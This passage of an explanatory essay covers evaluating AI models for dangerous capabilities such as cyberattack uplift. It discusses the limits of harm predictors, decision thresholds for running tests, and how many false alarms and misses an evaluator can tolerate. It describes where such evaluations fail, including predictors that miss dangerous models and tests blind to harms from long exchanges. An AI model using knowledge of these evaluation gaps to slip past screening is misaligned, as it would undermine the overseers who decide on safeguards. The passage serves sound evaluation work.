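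Finally, a predictor can only estimate harms that someone has thought to measure. The nine cyber risk models count economic damage but not psychological or physical injury. They also need a baseline number of attempts, which is zero for a new kind of attack, so multiplying it can't estimate the risk. Vaccaro and colleagues add harms that emerge only through long exchanges between a person and a model, which single-question tests can't detect.

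### False alarms and misses

With this much uncertainty, the evaluator needs a rule for acting on a prediction that may be wrong. A false alarm costs her an unnecessary test and perhaps delays a useful release. A miss could let a dangerous model through without safeguards. It makes sense to run a test when

chance that the model is dangerous × harm that the test would avert > cost of the test

Whether to run a cyberattack test depends on the spread of the prediction errors as much as on the predicted score. Suppose that a score of 60 or more calls for extra safeguards, and that detecting such a model is worth 50 times the cost of the test. The test is then worth running whenever the chance of reaching 60 exceeds 2%. If the predicted score is 40 and prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, that chance is 2.3%. For a model stronger than the source models,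 the standard deviation might be 15 points, which would raise the chance to 9%.

Vaccaro and colleagues agree that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend trials with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. This improves on the common practice of accepting a 20% chance of a miss, but it still makes misses as likely as false alarms. To make misses less likely than false alarms, researchers would have to accept more false positives or recruit more people.

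How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what follows them. If ten of 200 models are dangerous, a predictor that flags nine of them and 30% of the harmless ones raises 66 alarms, 57 of them false. Following each alarm with a few days of automated exercises is reasonable if it means finding nine dangerous models. If every alarm led to a laboratory trial with 153 people, the evaluator would soon run out of money and volunteers, and developers would have good reason to ignore her warnings. She can set a low bar for the automated exercises, then use their results instead of the predicted score to apply a higher bar for human trials. Because the predictor misses the tenth dangerous model, she should also test a few unflagged models at random. She can't otherwise learn how often it misses dangerous models.
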